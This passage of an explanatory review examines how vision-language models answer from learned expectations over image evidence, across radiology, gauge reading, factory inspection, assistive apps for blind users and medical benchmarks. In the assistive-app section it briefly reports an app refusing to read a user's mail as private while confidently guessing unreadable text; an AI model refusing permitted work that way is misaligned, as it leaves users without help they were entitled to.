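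GPT-4o may have answered a slightly different question from the one the researchers meant, despite the instruction, because "right" is ambiguous. Doctors normally mean the patient's right, which scans conventionally show on the left of the picture. But "above" and "below" have no such double meaning here, and accuracy was at chance with those questions included.

A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers placed markers, such as the letters A and B, on the two organs. When the question included both the organs' names and the letters, GPT-4o did only slightly better than before. When the question used only the letters ("Is the letter A below the letter B?"), GPT-4o was right more than 85% of the time. Pixtral was right more than 75% of the time with coloured dots.

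Finding two letters is easier than finding two organs, so these scores do not show that the models can read a CT scan. But the markers were on the image in both versions, so GPT-4o could have used them either way, and it still did much worse when the question also named the organs. The names appear to have led it to answer from the usual arrangement of organs instead of from the image. This does not explain the results for Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro, which did poorly even with markers on a blank white background and seem to have had trouble judging positions in any image.

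### Newer models

The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, and some newer models are much better at telling left from right. In July 2026, Chen, Shi and colleagues asked several models to draw a box around a named organ (*Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*). On the 56 requests that specified a side, such as "left kidney", GPT-5.5 never put the box in the wrong half of the picture, while Gemini 3 Flash did so 32% of the time and GPT-5.1 did so 75% of the time.

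GPT-5.1's error rate is well above the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that it placed left-sided organs on the left of the picture instead of following the convention. GPT-5.5's perfect record is an improvement, but Chen and colleagues did not choose their scans for unusual anatomy, so a model that applies the convention could pick the correct half without finding the kidney. GPT-5.5's boxes were rather inaccurate. Their average overlap with the correct boxes was 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match and a box always drawn in the centre scores 0.10.

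Flipped scans are a stricter test. In *AnatomiX, an Anatomy-Aware Grounded Multimodal Large Language Model for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026), researchers mirrored chest X-rays and found that a model called RadVLM often confused left and right, while AnatomiX, which they had designed around anatomy, remained accurate. For another new test, *SPARC-Rad* (2026), Tripathi, Seker and colleagues wrote 300 questions about anatomy and position but took all the images from healthy people, so a good score would reveal little about how well a model handles an anatomical variant.

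AdversarialAnatomyBench has no published results for the strongest models of late 2026. The closest recent evidence is a more general test by Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), published in *ClinEdge*. They gave 32 difficult cases from real patients, most of them orthopaedic, to seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the answers, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades. Only 21% of the answers passed, and in 11 cases all seven systems failed. On one hip X-ray, every system missed a second fracture. No system expressed uncertainty in any case it failed.

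Sharma and colleagues selected cases they expected to defeat a model relying on familiar patterns, so these figures are not everyday error rates. They also did not test doctors on the same cases. Missing a second fracture is also a different error from reporting a normal kidney where there is a fused one. But the results make it unlikely that the problem with unusual anatomy has disappeared in newer models.

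### From a missed variant to the wrong side: an illustration

In this invented case, a woman comes to an emergency department with severe pain under her left ribs. She has situs inversus but does not know it. *Partial Situs Inversus Complicating the Surgical and Diagnostic Course* explains that people with the condition often have no symptoms and may learn of it only from a scan or an operation. Her gallbladder is inflamed, and it is on her left. *Acute Cholecystitis in a Patient With Situs Inversus Totalis* warns that doctors can easily mistake this pain for gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining.

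A CT scan should prevent that mistake, but in this hospital a VLM writes the first draft of each report. It detects the inflammation correctly but places the gallbladder in the right upper abdomen, where gallbladders normally are. Most models tested on AdversarialAnatomyBench made the same kind of error, placing the tip of the heart on the left in patients who had it on the right.

If the emergency doctor relies on the draft, they will think the gallbladder is on the right, where it would not explain pain on the left. The doctor may then look for another cause, which delays treatment. If the surgeon relies on it, the team prepares for the usual operation and makes incisions under the right ribs, then sees on camera that the gallbladder is on the left. The team has to rearrange the equipment, perhaps make new incisions, and operate on mirrored anatomy they hadn't planned for.

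A radiologist would normally check the draft and a surgeon would look at the scan, so either could catch the error, but the draft matches what they both expect to read. They would immediately correct a report that put the gallbladder in the chest, but one that puts it on the right, where it usually is, looks normal.

Doctors also confuse left and right when they work without AI. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) cites a review of more than a million radiology reports in which most of the left-right errors found were clinically important.

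### Has anyone been harmed?

There appears to be no documented case of a VLM harming a patient by missing an anatomical variant. The nearest reports concern other kinds of AI. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) covers TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. According to Reuters, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury involving TruDi before the manufacturer added AI in 2021. Afterward, it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured. Most of the injuries allegedly involved wrong information about the instruments' location. Another report to the FDA alleged that AI software for ultrasound assigned fetal structures to the wrong body parts.

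None of these reports is confirmed, and the FDA does not use them to establish causes. TruDi's current owner says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury. The number of reports may have risen because more surgeons were using the system. Neither product is a general VLM, and nothing in the reports suggests that the patients had unusual anatomy.

The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence of safety. TechTarget's article *ECRI* (2026) cites US government data showing that about half of patient harms go unreported. In the example above, the hospital might record a difficult operation without mentioning the draft report.

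Hospitals can also use approved software built for a single task, which may perform better than a general VLM. *Limitations in Chest X-Ray Interpretation by Vision-Capable Large Language Models* cites a comparison in which readers found about 60 to 62% of an approved chest X-ray system's interpretations acceptable, compared with 43 to 45% of GPT-4o's. That comparison was not about rare anatomy, and Mayer and colleagues tested no approved devices. Whether such software would recognise a horseshoe kidney depends on whether its developers trained and tested it on scans that show one.

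## What goes wrong in industrial inspection and instrument reading?

An inspector looks for anything abnormal, such as a scratched casing, a missing screw or a gauge that reads higher than usual. A model that reports how things normally look will miss these, but it can still seem accurate because defects are rare. Factories have an advantage over hospitals because a manufacturer specifies what each part should look like and can photograph a good one for comparison, whereas every patient's anatomy is a little different.

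Current VLMs are poor at much of this work, though it is often unclear whether priors or weak vision are to blame.

### Reading dials and scales

*Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MeasureBench, a set of 2,442 questions about instruments such as pressure gauges, rulers, water meters and clocks. Just over half use real photographs, and the rest use computer-generated images with random readings. An answer is correct if it has the right unit and falls within an accepted range, such as 62 to 66 psi for a gauge that shows 64.

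Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 18 models, read 30.2% of the real instruments correctly, and GPT-5 read 19.8%. Most models gave the right unit more than 90% of the time, so they usually identified the kind of instrument correctly. Gemini read 80% of digital displays correctly, but 32% of dials and 4% of instruments that combine several kinds of scale.

Lin and colleagues mainly blame imprecise vision. The models often described the right procedure but misjudged the pointer's position, sometimes by a single mark. Step-by-step instructions raised Gemini's score by only 1.6 points, and reasoning before answering helped little. Some correct readings were lucky. For example, Gemini misjudged the spacing of the marks on a measuring cylinder, then made a second mistake that cancelled out the first.

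### Why models say "10:10"

Clocks give the clearest sign that models answer from memory. Advertisers usually set clocks and watches to 10:10 because it looks attractive, so that time appears in training data far more often than any other. Lin and colleagues avoided photographs of clocks showing 10:10, but GPT-5 still gave that answer for 20.34% of the real clocks, and the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave it for 72.88%. The percentages fit a set of 118 photographs, which would mean GPT-5 answered "10:10" for 24 of them.

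Smaller versions of the same model, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, did so for 24% and 21%. All three have image encoders of the same size, so the larger language model may have had a stronger prior.

On other readings, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers similarly clustered at multiples of ten, although the true readings did not. A model that does this might still report 60 psi after the pressure has risen to 64. But people also round when they can't read a scale exactly, so the clustering could stem from poor vision.

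The tendency to answer "10:10" seems to affect which wrong answer a model gives more than how often it is wrong. Llama 4 Maverick answered "10:10" for less than 1% of the real clocks, yet it read only 12.1% of real dials correctly, almost the same as Qwen2.5-VL-72B's 12.2%. The comparison is rough because clocks make up only about a sixth of those dials, but it fits the Bayesian account given earlier, in which a model that can barely tell where the hands point answers from its prior.

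A retraining experiment supports this view. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning on 3,900 generated images, in which the clocks showed all times equally often. The model's share of "10:10" answers on real clocks fell from 23.73% to 3.39%, but its accuracy on all real instruments rose only from 14.6% to 19.7%. On generated instruments, its accuracy rose from 10.9% to 35.2%.

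The training method also affected accuracy. When the researchers instead trained the model to reproduce the correct answers, its accuracy tripled on generated images but fell to 12.5% on real ones. Older software designed specifically for gauges also did badly on unfamiliar instruments, and one system read only 8.5% of the real dials correctly. A plant that buys or trains a gauge reader therefore needs to test it on photographs of its own gauges.

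### The same trouble with gauges

*State Beyond Appearance* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended the work on clocks to gauges. The researchers generated pictures of both, varying the camera angle and lighting while keeping the reading the same. Under good conditions, Google's newer Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact reading for 6.3% of the clocks and 13.8% of the gauges. These figures fell to 3.1% and 8.7% when both the angle and the lighting changed.

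Exact matching is a strict standard, and many of the errors were small. Under good conditions, Gemini's score on the clocks rises from 6.3% to 22% if readings can be off by one minute, and to 41% if they can be off by five. It still misread more than half of the clocks by over five minutes.

Hu and colleagues trace the problem to how models represent images. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, often represented pictures of the same reading from different angles quite differently, while its representations of 12:00 and 12:01 were hard to tell apart. If a model's representations of two readings are nearly the same, it can't report the difference, even if it doesn't rely on priors at all.

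The researchers also tried to fix the problem by retraining the model in three stages, the first of which changed only the part that processes images. On the hardest clock pictures, that stage alone raised accuracy from 2% to 7%, more than either of the other stages did alone. All three together raised it to 20%. This is further good evidence that weak vision limits dial reading, but the researchers did not test whether priors also contribute.

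### Estimating size without measuring

A single photograph usually doesn't show how big something is, because a small object nearby can look the same as a large one further away. People and models have to estimate size from what they know about the object and its surroundings. In *Ill-Posed by Design*, Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) tested what evidence VLMs rely on to do this. They measured objects in 70 everyday scenes with a tape measure and asked 331 questions such as "How tall is this microwave?" An answer counted as correct if it was within 10% of the true size.

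ChatGPT 5.5 answered 36.9% of the questions correctly without seeing the photographs. All 12 open VLMs did worse with the photographs, and the best two scored 30.8%. One person who saw the photographs scored 39.3%, so there was little to gain from them. On a larger set of 10,482 questions about nine kinds of object, two of the VLMs scored 38.9% and 43.6%, beating ChatGPT's 32.4%.

This comparison doesn't prove that the VLMs ignored the photographs, because ChatGPT 5.5 may have more stored knowledge of object sizes. It is fairer to compare each model's scores with and without the photographs. In the everyday scenes, Qwen3-VL-235B scored 30.8% with them and 20.8% without, so it did use them.

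But the models mostly used the photographs to identify the object. When the researchers masked everything except the object, and then showed a different object instead, accuracy fell clearly in eight of the 12 models, by about 20 points in Qwen3-VL-235B. Enlarging the object in the picture did not change any model's typical estimate. Distorting the picture's perspective reliably lowered accuracy in only one model.

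A bracket that is 10% too long still looks like the same bracket, so a model that answers from memory would probably report the standard length. A ruler in the photograph would help a person, but the best model in MeasureBench read only 22% of rulers and other straight scales correctly.

### Finding defects

The usual test of VLMs on manufactured products is MMAD, which has seven types of multiple-choice question. Five test whether the model can detect, classify, locate, describe and analyse defects, and two test whether it can identify and analyse the product. Models normally also receive a photograph of a defect-free example.

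Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AD-Copilot*, trained a specialised inspection model that averaged 82.3% across the seven types, more than ordinary people but less than experts. Despite this average, the model was weak at the central task.

| | Average of all seven types | Is there a defect? | What is the product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 86.7% | 95.2% | 86.1% |
| Ordinary people | 78.7% | 86.9% | 89.6% |
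| AD-Copilot | 82.3% | 74.0% | 91.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 77.0% | 72.7% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 68.6% | 95.0% |

The defect score gives equal weight to good and defective products, so random guessing would score 50%. All three models were better than the experts at identifying the product but more than 20 points worse at deciding whether it was defective.

Reasoning made some models worse at answering the defect question. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 56.3%, compared with 68.7% for the ordinary version, and Seed1.5-VL fell from 65.3% to 55.9%. AD-Copilot, which had learned to reason specifically about defects, did not get worse.

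When VLMs are wrong, they often pass a defective part. *EAGLE* (Peng, Huang and Choi, 2026) tested five VLMs on VisA, a collection of product photographs. About 89% of the parts that Qwen2.5-VL-7B flagged were defective, but it found only 61% of the defective parts. LLaVA-NeXT found 19%, and PatchCore, a conventional detector, found 80%. The VLMs' misses could come from a prior that parts are normal or from an inability to see small defects.

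### Comparing with a known-good part

A reference photograph lets a model check a circuit board for differences instead of having to recall what a normal board looks like. PatchCore stores features from small patches of images of good parts, then measures how far each patch of a new image is from the closest stored one. Its standard for what is normal comes from those examples, not from general knowledge about the product.

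VLMs gain less from a reference. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 68.9% on MMAD with no reference image, 72.2% with one and 71.6% with eight. Jiang and colleagues explain that an ordinary VLM encodes each image separately and compares them only in the language model, by which time subtle details may be lost. It can notice a hole this way but may miss a scratch.

AD-Copilot therefore has a module that compares the two pictures' features before they reach the language model and passes on the differences as 100 additional tokens. The model scored 82.3% with this module and 80.5% with the same training but without it, so most of the gain over the original 72.2% came from training on inspection data.

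A reference image can make accuracy worse. *RobustMAD* (Arunan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most of them small enough for a factory to run on its own equipment. Phi-4-Multimodal had the largest drop, scoring 12.2 points lower on questions with a reference image than on questions about a single image. Qwen3-VL-4B had the largest gain, at 8.3 points. The two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, but that can't explain why some models did better with a reference image and others did worse.

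Patch-by-patch comparison can also miss an intact part in the wrong place, because the part can match a stored patch perfectly. PatchCore rates a defective product as more anomalous than a good one about 98% of the time on MVTec AD, a standard collection of product photographs, but only 80% of the time on MVTec LOCO, which includes misplaced and missing parts.

In *ADClaw*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) address this by giving a model reference images and written rules about how each product should look. The model then writes and runs code to check a suspected defect. For a tray of pushpins, it checked that every compartment was occupied and every pin straight, and found a bent pin in the second row. People prepare and review the rules, so staff can correct a wrong expectation more easily than if the model had learned it in training.

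Another option is to let a conventional detector find the defects and a VLM describe them. When Peng and colleagues gave PatchCore's results to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the VLM's accuracy on VisA rose from 76.0% to 86.5%, slightly below the 88.0% that PatchCore scored alone. On MVTec AD, the combination scored 94.4% and PatchCore alone scored 92.1%.

### Is the cause a prior or weak vision?

Most of these researchers do not blame priors. Jiang and colleagues point to the lack of industrial images in training and to separate encoding. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) asked Qwen3-VL to locate cracks, rust and crumbling concrete in pictures of civil structures, and attributes the model's low detection rate to its limited ability to locate things visually. The researchers checked that badly formatted answers were not the cause, but this does not rule out priors.

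Arunan and colleagues suspect that priors cause some errors, but they base this on a few examples. In one, Qwen3-VL-4B called a four-pronged nut hexagonal, perhaps because so many nuts are. In another, the model described a cable's frayed, exposed copper when asked whether the object had any defects, but reported intact insulation when asked to "Confirm that there are no major defects". Poor vision can't easily explain the second answer, since the model had detected the damage in the same picture. But the wording of the request changed the answer, which is different from a learned expectation about cables.

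The most direct test comes from construction safety. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) examines why VLMs raise so many false alarms about workers being struck by excavators. A model might fail to detect the worker or excavator, misjudge the distance between them, or detect the objects and their distance correctly but still answer "hazard" because it associates workers near excavators with danger. Zhou tested two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, on 355 pairs of scenes that differed only in whether the worker stood close to the excavator or well clear.

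Qwen and InternVL both recognised the worker and the excavator. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could also tell fairly well whether the two were near each other or far apart, ranking a near scene above a far one 82% of the time for Qwen and 91% for InternVL. Yet Qwen called 74% of the safe scenes hazardous, and InternVL called all of them hazardous. When Zhou removed the worker, Qwen called only 11% hazardous. The worker's presence affected the hazard score 2.4 times as much as distance did for Qwen, and 3.2 times as much for InternVL.

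Excessive caution could also cause false alarms, but Zhou found evidence that the models were not using information they had. Moving the alarm threshold helped Qwen less than basing the decision partly on the model's internal representation of distance. The second method raised the share of safe scenes Qwen passed from 36% to 58%, while the share of real hazards it caught stayed the same. That is still far from reliable, and some of the remaining errors may come from distances the model did not register accurately.

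In this case, the prior led to false alarms rather than missed hazards. Which error a prior causes depends on what the model associates with the scene. If it associates a worker beside an excavator with danger, it can report a hazard that isn't there, and if it associates a familiar product with good condition, it can miss a defect. False alarms also do harm if site staff learn to ignore them.

There is otherwise very little direct evidence about inspection. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that ten models often reported removed parts as visible, but the test was small and exploratory, and they describe several possible causes. No published study appears to separate the effects of priors from those of weak vision for factory defects or for damage to bridges and other infrastructure. A study could do this by putting the same scratch on a familiar product and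 on an unfamiliar shape with the same surface. If a model found the scratch only on the unfamiliar shape, weak vision could not explain why it missed the scratch on the product.

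## What goes wrong for blind and low-vision users?

A blind person who asks an app whether a can holds pears or peaches often can't check the answer, whereas an inspector who doubts a gauge reading can look at the gauge again. A guess also sounds the same as a correct reading of the label. People interviewed for *More Than Just Access* (2026) generally could not verify what AI tools told them about images. One caught a mistake in a measurement, but only because they already knew the subject.

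The photographs are also harder to interpret, because people who can't see the screen often take pictures that are blurred, rotated or missing part of the object. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, cite an earlier study in which only 46% of 265 photographs of medicine packaging were legible. When a label is hard to read, the answer depends more on the model's prior expectations. That is reasonable if the answer is presented as a guess. *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark for evaluating visual assistants, counts a definite answer to a blurry or ambiguous image as a failure.

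### Two weeks with an app built on GPT-4o

For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe their photographs and answer follow-up questions. Each person used it for two weeks in late 2024, and together they produced 551 diary entries.

The app began with a one-sentence description of each photograph, and 92% of these descriptions had no errors. Its answers to follow-up questions were much worse. The researchers judged that 549 of the questions could be answered from the photographs, and sorted the results as follows:

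- 56.6% of the answers were correct and complete.
- 6.4% were correct but incomplete.
- 22.2% contained false information.
- In 10.8% of cases, the app declined to answer.
- In the remaining 4%, it ignored the question or a technical fault prevented a reply.

The app's answers contained something false for 26% of the questions it tried to answer. Users most often asked it to read text, and 35% of those questions got an answer with false information, such as a wrong cooking time or medicine dose. When the text was unreadable, the app still tended to give a confident answer.

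Even so, participants rated their trust in the app at 3.76 out of 5 on average and their satisfaction at 4.13. Only 6% of completed entries had a trust rating of 1 or 2, typically because someone had discovered an error by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. One participant asked whether a cheese had any blue mould. The app said no, but a friend nearby could see the mould. Without the friend, the participant might well have given that answer a high rating, so the ratings partly measure how often people discovered errors.

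The mould error is what we would expect if the model answered from memory, because most cheese that people photograph is probably not mouldy. But the model may instead have missed a small patch, and the diary data are not enough to tell which happened.

### How faults in a photograph affect accuracy

Garg and colleagues measured the effect of photo quality using 1,859 pictures of household products that blind people had taken. They kept only pictures in which they could identify the product themselves, sometimes after searching online. A model's description counted as correct only if it got the product, brand and variety right, so "beans" was not enough for a can of Great Value light red kidney beans.

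| Fault | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Rotation | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Poor framing | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Blur | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Poor framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
| Blur and poor framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
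| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| All three | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| Any fault | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini were nearly perfect on good photographs but wrong on more than a quarter of the faulty ones. GPT-4.1 did worse with two faults than with all three, but this probably means little because some of the groups are small. The scoring was strict, and some of the descriptions marked wrong would have been good enough for many purposes. Newer models probably do better, but Garg and colleagues tested the kinds of model that blind people were using in 2025.

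### Familiar substitutes and plain misreadings

Garg and colleagues published examples of misreadings and of errors in which the model named a familiar product instead of the real one, but they did not count how many there were of each.

One photograph showed part of a 12-pack of Sprite Zero, with the word "zero" visible but not the brand. Gemini, Llama and Molmo called it Pepsi, and GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper. Gemini identified a badly framed box of Corn Pops as Cap'n Crunch, another cereal. Molmo called a box of Honey Nut Cheerios "Froot Loops" and described the cartoon bee on the front as holding a Froot Loop. It evidently recognised the bee but described the rest of the picture to fit the wrong brand.

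Other answers look like plain misreadings. GPT-4.1 read the brand on a rotated carton of Dawn orange juice as "Dalin", while Llama read it as "Dair" and Molmo as "Dewon". Llama and Molmo read "Aucinex" on a blurred, rotated box of the cough medicine Mucinex that had half of the "M" out of the frame. A model answering from memory would be unlikely to name a brand that doesn't exist, so these models seem to have relied on the letters in the image and misread them.

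GPT-4.1 and Gemini correctly named Mucinex in the same photograph, probably because they had learned the brand name in training and could fill in the missing half-letter. They also identified a bag of Tide Pods from the letters "Tid" and "DS". Filling in missing text this way can produce a correct or a wrong answer, and the user cannot tell which from the wording.

Some errors fit neither description. Gemini mistook a blurred can of kidney beans for Dole strawberries, perhaps because both are red. Even the Pepsi answers may come partly from the picture, since the Sprite box was blue and so is much of Pepsi's packaging. Researchers could test this by changing the box's colour. If the answer were still "Pepsi", the colour could not be the reason.

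### How people check the answers

Garg and colleagues also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people who used AI to describe images. Most (63%) needed two or three photographs to get the information they wanted. Taking several photographs can also be a way to check the AI's answer. One participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) described taking three or four pictures from different angles and believing the answer "bottle" if the AI gave it three times. Another scanned the barcode first, then checked whether the AI's description matched.

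In *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 11 blind people recorded 418 interactions with Be My AI, an assistant in the Be My Eyes app. Some repeated questions about colours to see whether the answer changed, compared several apps, or walked up to an object and touched it. For medicines, they preferred to ask a sighted person or compare several AI tools.

Some of these checks are much stronger than others. Repeating a question about the same photograph gives the model no new evidence, and although a new photograph does, the model's prior stays the same. A second app may run on a similar model. The three AI tools that survey respondents used most, Be My AI, Seeing AI and ChatGPT, all relied on OpenAI's GPT-4 family at the time. Scanning a barcode is a better check because the scanner looks up the product in a database without relying on the model.

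Challenging the model's answer is also risky. When Be My AI read the price of a dog bed as $699.90, a participant asked whether the price was $69.99, and the app corrected its answer. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues could not tell whether the model had re-examined the picture or just repeated the participant's suggestion.

Users don't always check an AI's answer, even when it matters. More than half of those surveyed said they rarely or never asked a sighted person to confirm a product description, and 45% said they would mostly or always rely on AI alone to read a medicine label. In the Be My AI study, a few participants accepted wrong readings of microwave and washing machine controls, which were hard to verify. One participant trusted the app with text on packages because it "would not invent information". *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites research showing that blind users sometimes treat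 AI as more authoritative and reliable than it is.

One person in the diary study gradually stopped checking the app's answers after a run of accurate ones. An unnoticed error seems like another accurate answer, so trust can grow even while the app is making mistakes.

### Blaming the photograph

Sakib and colleagues found that people often blamed themselves when the AI got something wrong. They assumed they had held the camera badly or the lighting was poor. "It's garbage in, garbage out," one said. The finding comes from six interviews, so it doesn't show how common this is among blind users generally.

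Users who blame their photographs for a model's mistakes are partly right, because blur and poor framing make models less accurate. But even when a photograph is too poor to identify a product, the model shouldn't confidently name the wrong one. Users who blame the photograph may take a better one next time but still trust the model when its answer sounds confident.

The apps also do little to help people tell whether the problem is the photograph or the answer. Only six of the 86 people surveyed were very or extremely confident that they would know why an app said a photograph wasn't good enough.

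### Showing where descriptions disagree

*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) presents a tool that automates the habit of comparing apps. It prompts GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to describe the same image three times each. Another model then combines the nine descriptions into one, with alternatives such as "a small side table or a nightstand", and summarizes where the models' descriptions match, where they conflict and which details come from only one model.

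Fifteen blind people who had used AI descriptions before tried the tool on nine difficult images, including unclear photographs, charts and a map. They had up to four minutes per image to point out anything unreliable in what they read. Each person received a single description for three of the images, a plain list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the combined description and summary for the remaining three.

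| What participants read | Doubtful claims reported per image | Perceived reliability (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 5.78 |
| A list of nine | 2.24 | 4.76 |
| Combined description and summary | 2.62 | 3.93 |

With the combined version, people reported 4.9 times as many doubtful claims as with a single description. They were selective in what they doubted. Excluding matters of opinion and irrelevant comments, 13 of the 104 claims they reported were sound, compared with 5 of 23 for single descriptions. Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred seeing the variations.

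The 4.9 figure probably exaggerates the benefit, because nine descriptions contain more claims than one and therefore more mistakes to find. It also doesn't show what share of the mistakes people missed. Lower trust was appropriate here because the researchers chose difficult images, but on easy images the tool might make people doubt accurate descriptions.

### When all the descriptions are wrong

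The tool's main weakness is that it can't reveal a mistake that all the models make. If they share a prior, they may all give the same wrong answer, and the summary will list it as a point of agreement. For example, a summary of the answers that Vo and colleagues got about the five-legged puma would have shown complete agreement on four legs.

Product photographs can have the same effect. Three of the four models in the product study said "Pepsi" for the Sprite Zero box, so a summary of their answers would have made Pepsi look like the best-supported one. All four took a can of Manwich, a sauce for sloppy joes, for some kind of tomato product, possibly because the tomatoes on the label were more visible than the name. The same part of a picture can mislead several models, as can a shared prior.

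Running each model three times adds little protection, since a model usually repeats its errors. Using models from different companies helps more, but Bugaud compared 17 models and found that their results were far from independent.

Suppose that models all get the main fact wrong in 20 of 100 photographs and all give the right answer in the other 80. In 10 of the 20, they give different wrong answers, and in the other 10, they all give the same one. A user who rejects every answer on which the models disagree avoids the first 10 errors. The models agree on the remaining 90 photographs but are wrong about 10 of them, or 11%. This is lower than the original 20%, but still too high for reading a medicine label.

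Chen and colleagues' results suggest that users would seldom catch errors that all the models shared, though the study did not measure how often users accepted them. With the combined version, participants gave inconsistency as the reason for 112 of the 118 claims they reported. One said the list of agreements made her feel "pretty secure". Disagreement also misled one participant, who doubted a correct detail about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it.

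For important questions, it is therefore safer to add a check that doesn't rely on a VLM, such as a barcode, touch or a sighted person.

### Errors and independence

These tools are still much better than what blind people had before. In an earlier diary study by some of the same researchers, which used an older captioning model, only 32% of descriptions matched how a person would describe the scene. With GPT-4o, 92% of the initial descriptions had no errors. One participant, a Paralympic athlete, used the new app to check on her guide dog while she ran on a treadmill. Another photographed his boxes before moving house, then asked the app where a particular one was.

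The alternative to using AI is often to ask a person, wait for help or go without the information. Asking a person can also mean giving up privacy. In the survey, 56% said they would mostly or always use AI alone when privacy mattered most, but 53% said they would mostly or always turn to a person when safety mattered most.

It makes sense to check more carefully when a mistake would be serious. One person Sakib and colleagues interviewed double-checked medicines but didn't care whether a can of soda was Coke or Pepsi. However, an ordinary item can turn out to be dangerous. An app told one survey respondent that a can of pears contained peaches, which the respondent's husband was very allergic to. If it had mistaken peaches for pears, he could have been in danger.

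If these apps declined to answer more often, they would avoid some errors, but users would lose some of the independence the apps give them. The app in the diary study often declined at the wrong times. It refused to read one person's mail because the contents seemed private, yet it guessed at text that was too blurred for anyone to read. It would have been more useful and safer if it had read the mail and said that it couldn't make out the blurred text.

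## Do benchmark scores show that a model has read the image?

A high benchmark score does not by itself show that a model read the images. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which developers use to compare models. The score counts every correct answer, including any that the model got from the wording of the question, the list of options, or a copy of the question in its training data. On several widely used medical benchmarks, models keep most of their accuracy when researchers remove the images.

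### Taking the images away

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, put leading models through six tests. The first test removed the images from multiple-choice questions published by two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question pairs a short description of a patient with one or more images. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the 743 NEJM questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the 1,141 *JAMA* questions.

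The small drop on *JAMA* may be due to the questions rather than a flaw in the model. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks for the study judged that most *JAMA* questions could be answered from the text, so a good doctor would presumably also do well on them without the images.

The second test avoided this problem. It used 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed needed the image. Many only asked "What is the diagnosis?" and listed five diseases. Random guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them. The other recent models scored about the same as GPT-5 without the images.

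| Model | 175 questions, with image | Same questions, no image | 40 questions, original image | Same questions, swapped image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 36.7% | 41.7% |

GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images because it often declined to answer. Declining was the right response, but the benchmark's scoring made GPT-4o look like the worst of the five. On *JAMA* it lost only one point without the images, so it seems to have declined mainly when the text gave it little information.

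### Changing the options

In the next two tests, Gu and colleagues tried to find out why 37.7% of the answers had been correct. When they shuffled the options, GPT-5 without the image got 10 fewer of the 175 questions right. They conclude that models rely partly on the order of the options. But with the image, GPT-5 got eight more right after the shuffle. They attribute that gain mostly to random variation, and the loss of 10 could be random too.

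Replacing the wrong options had a much larger effect. When all four wrong options came from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%, the rate expected from guessing. With the image, its accuracy rose to 90.9%, because the unrelated options were easy to rule out. So without the image, GPT-5 had been using clues from the original set of diseases listed as options. It may have recognised the questions, which are online, or learned how question writers tend to choose wrong answers to go with a right one.

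In a variant of this test, the researchers replaced one wrong option with "Unknown". Without the image, a model should have chosen "Unknown", which would have lowered its accuracy. Instead, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini scored 5 to 9 points higher, roughly as expected if they ignored "Unknown" and chose from the remaining diseases.

### Swapping the image

In the fifth test, Gu and colleagues took 40 NEJM questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. They took this as a sign that the models had learned to link particular pictures with particular answers and were not interpreting the images.

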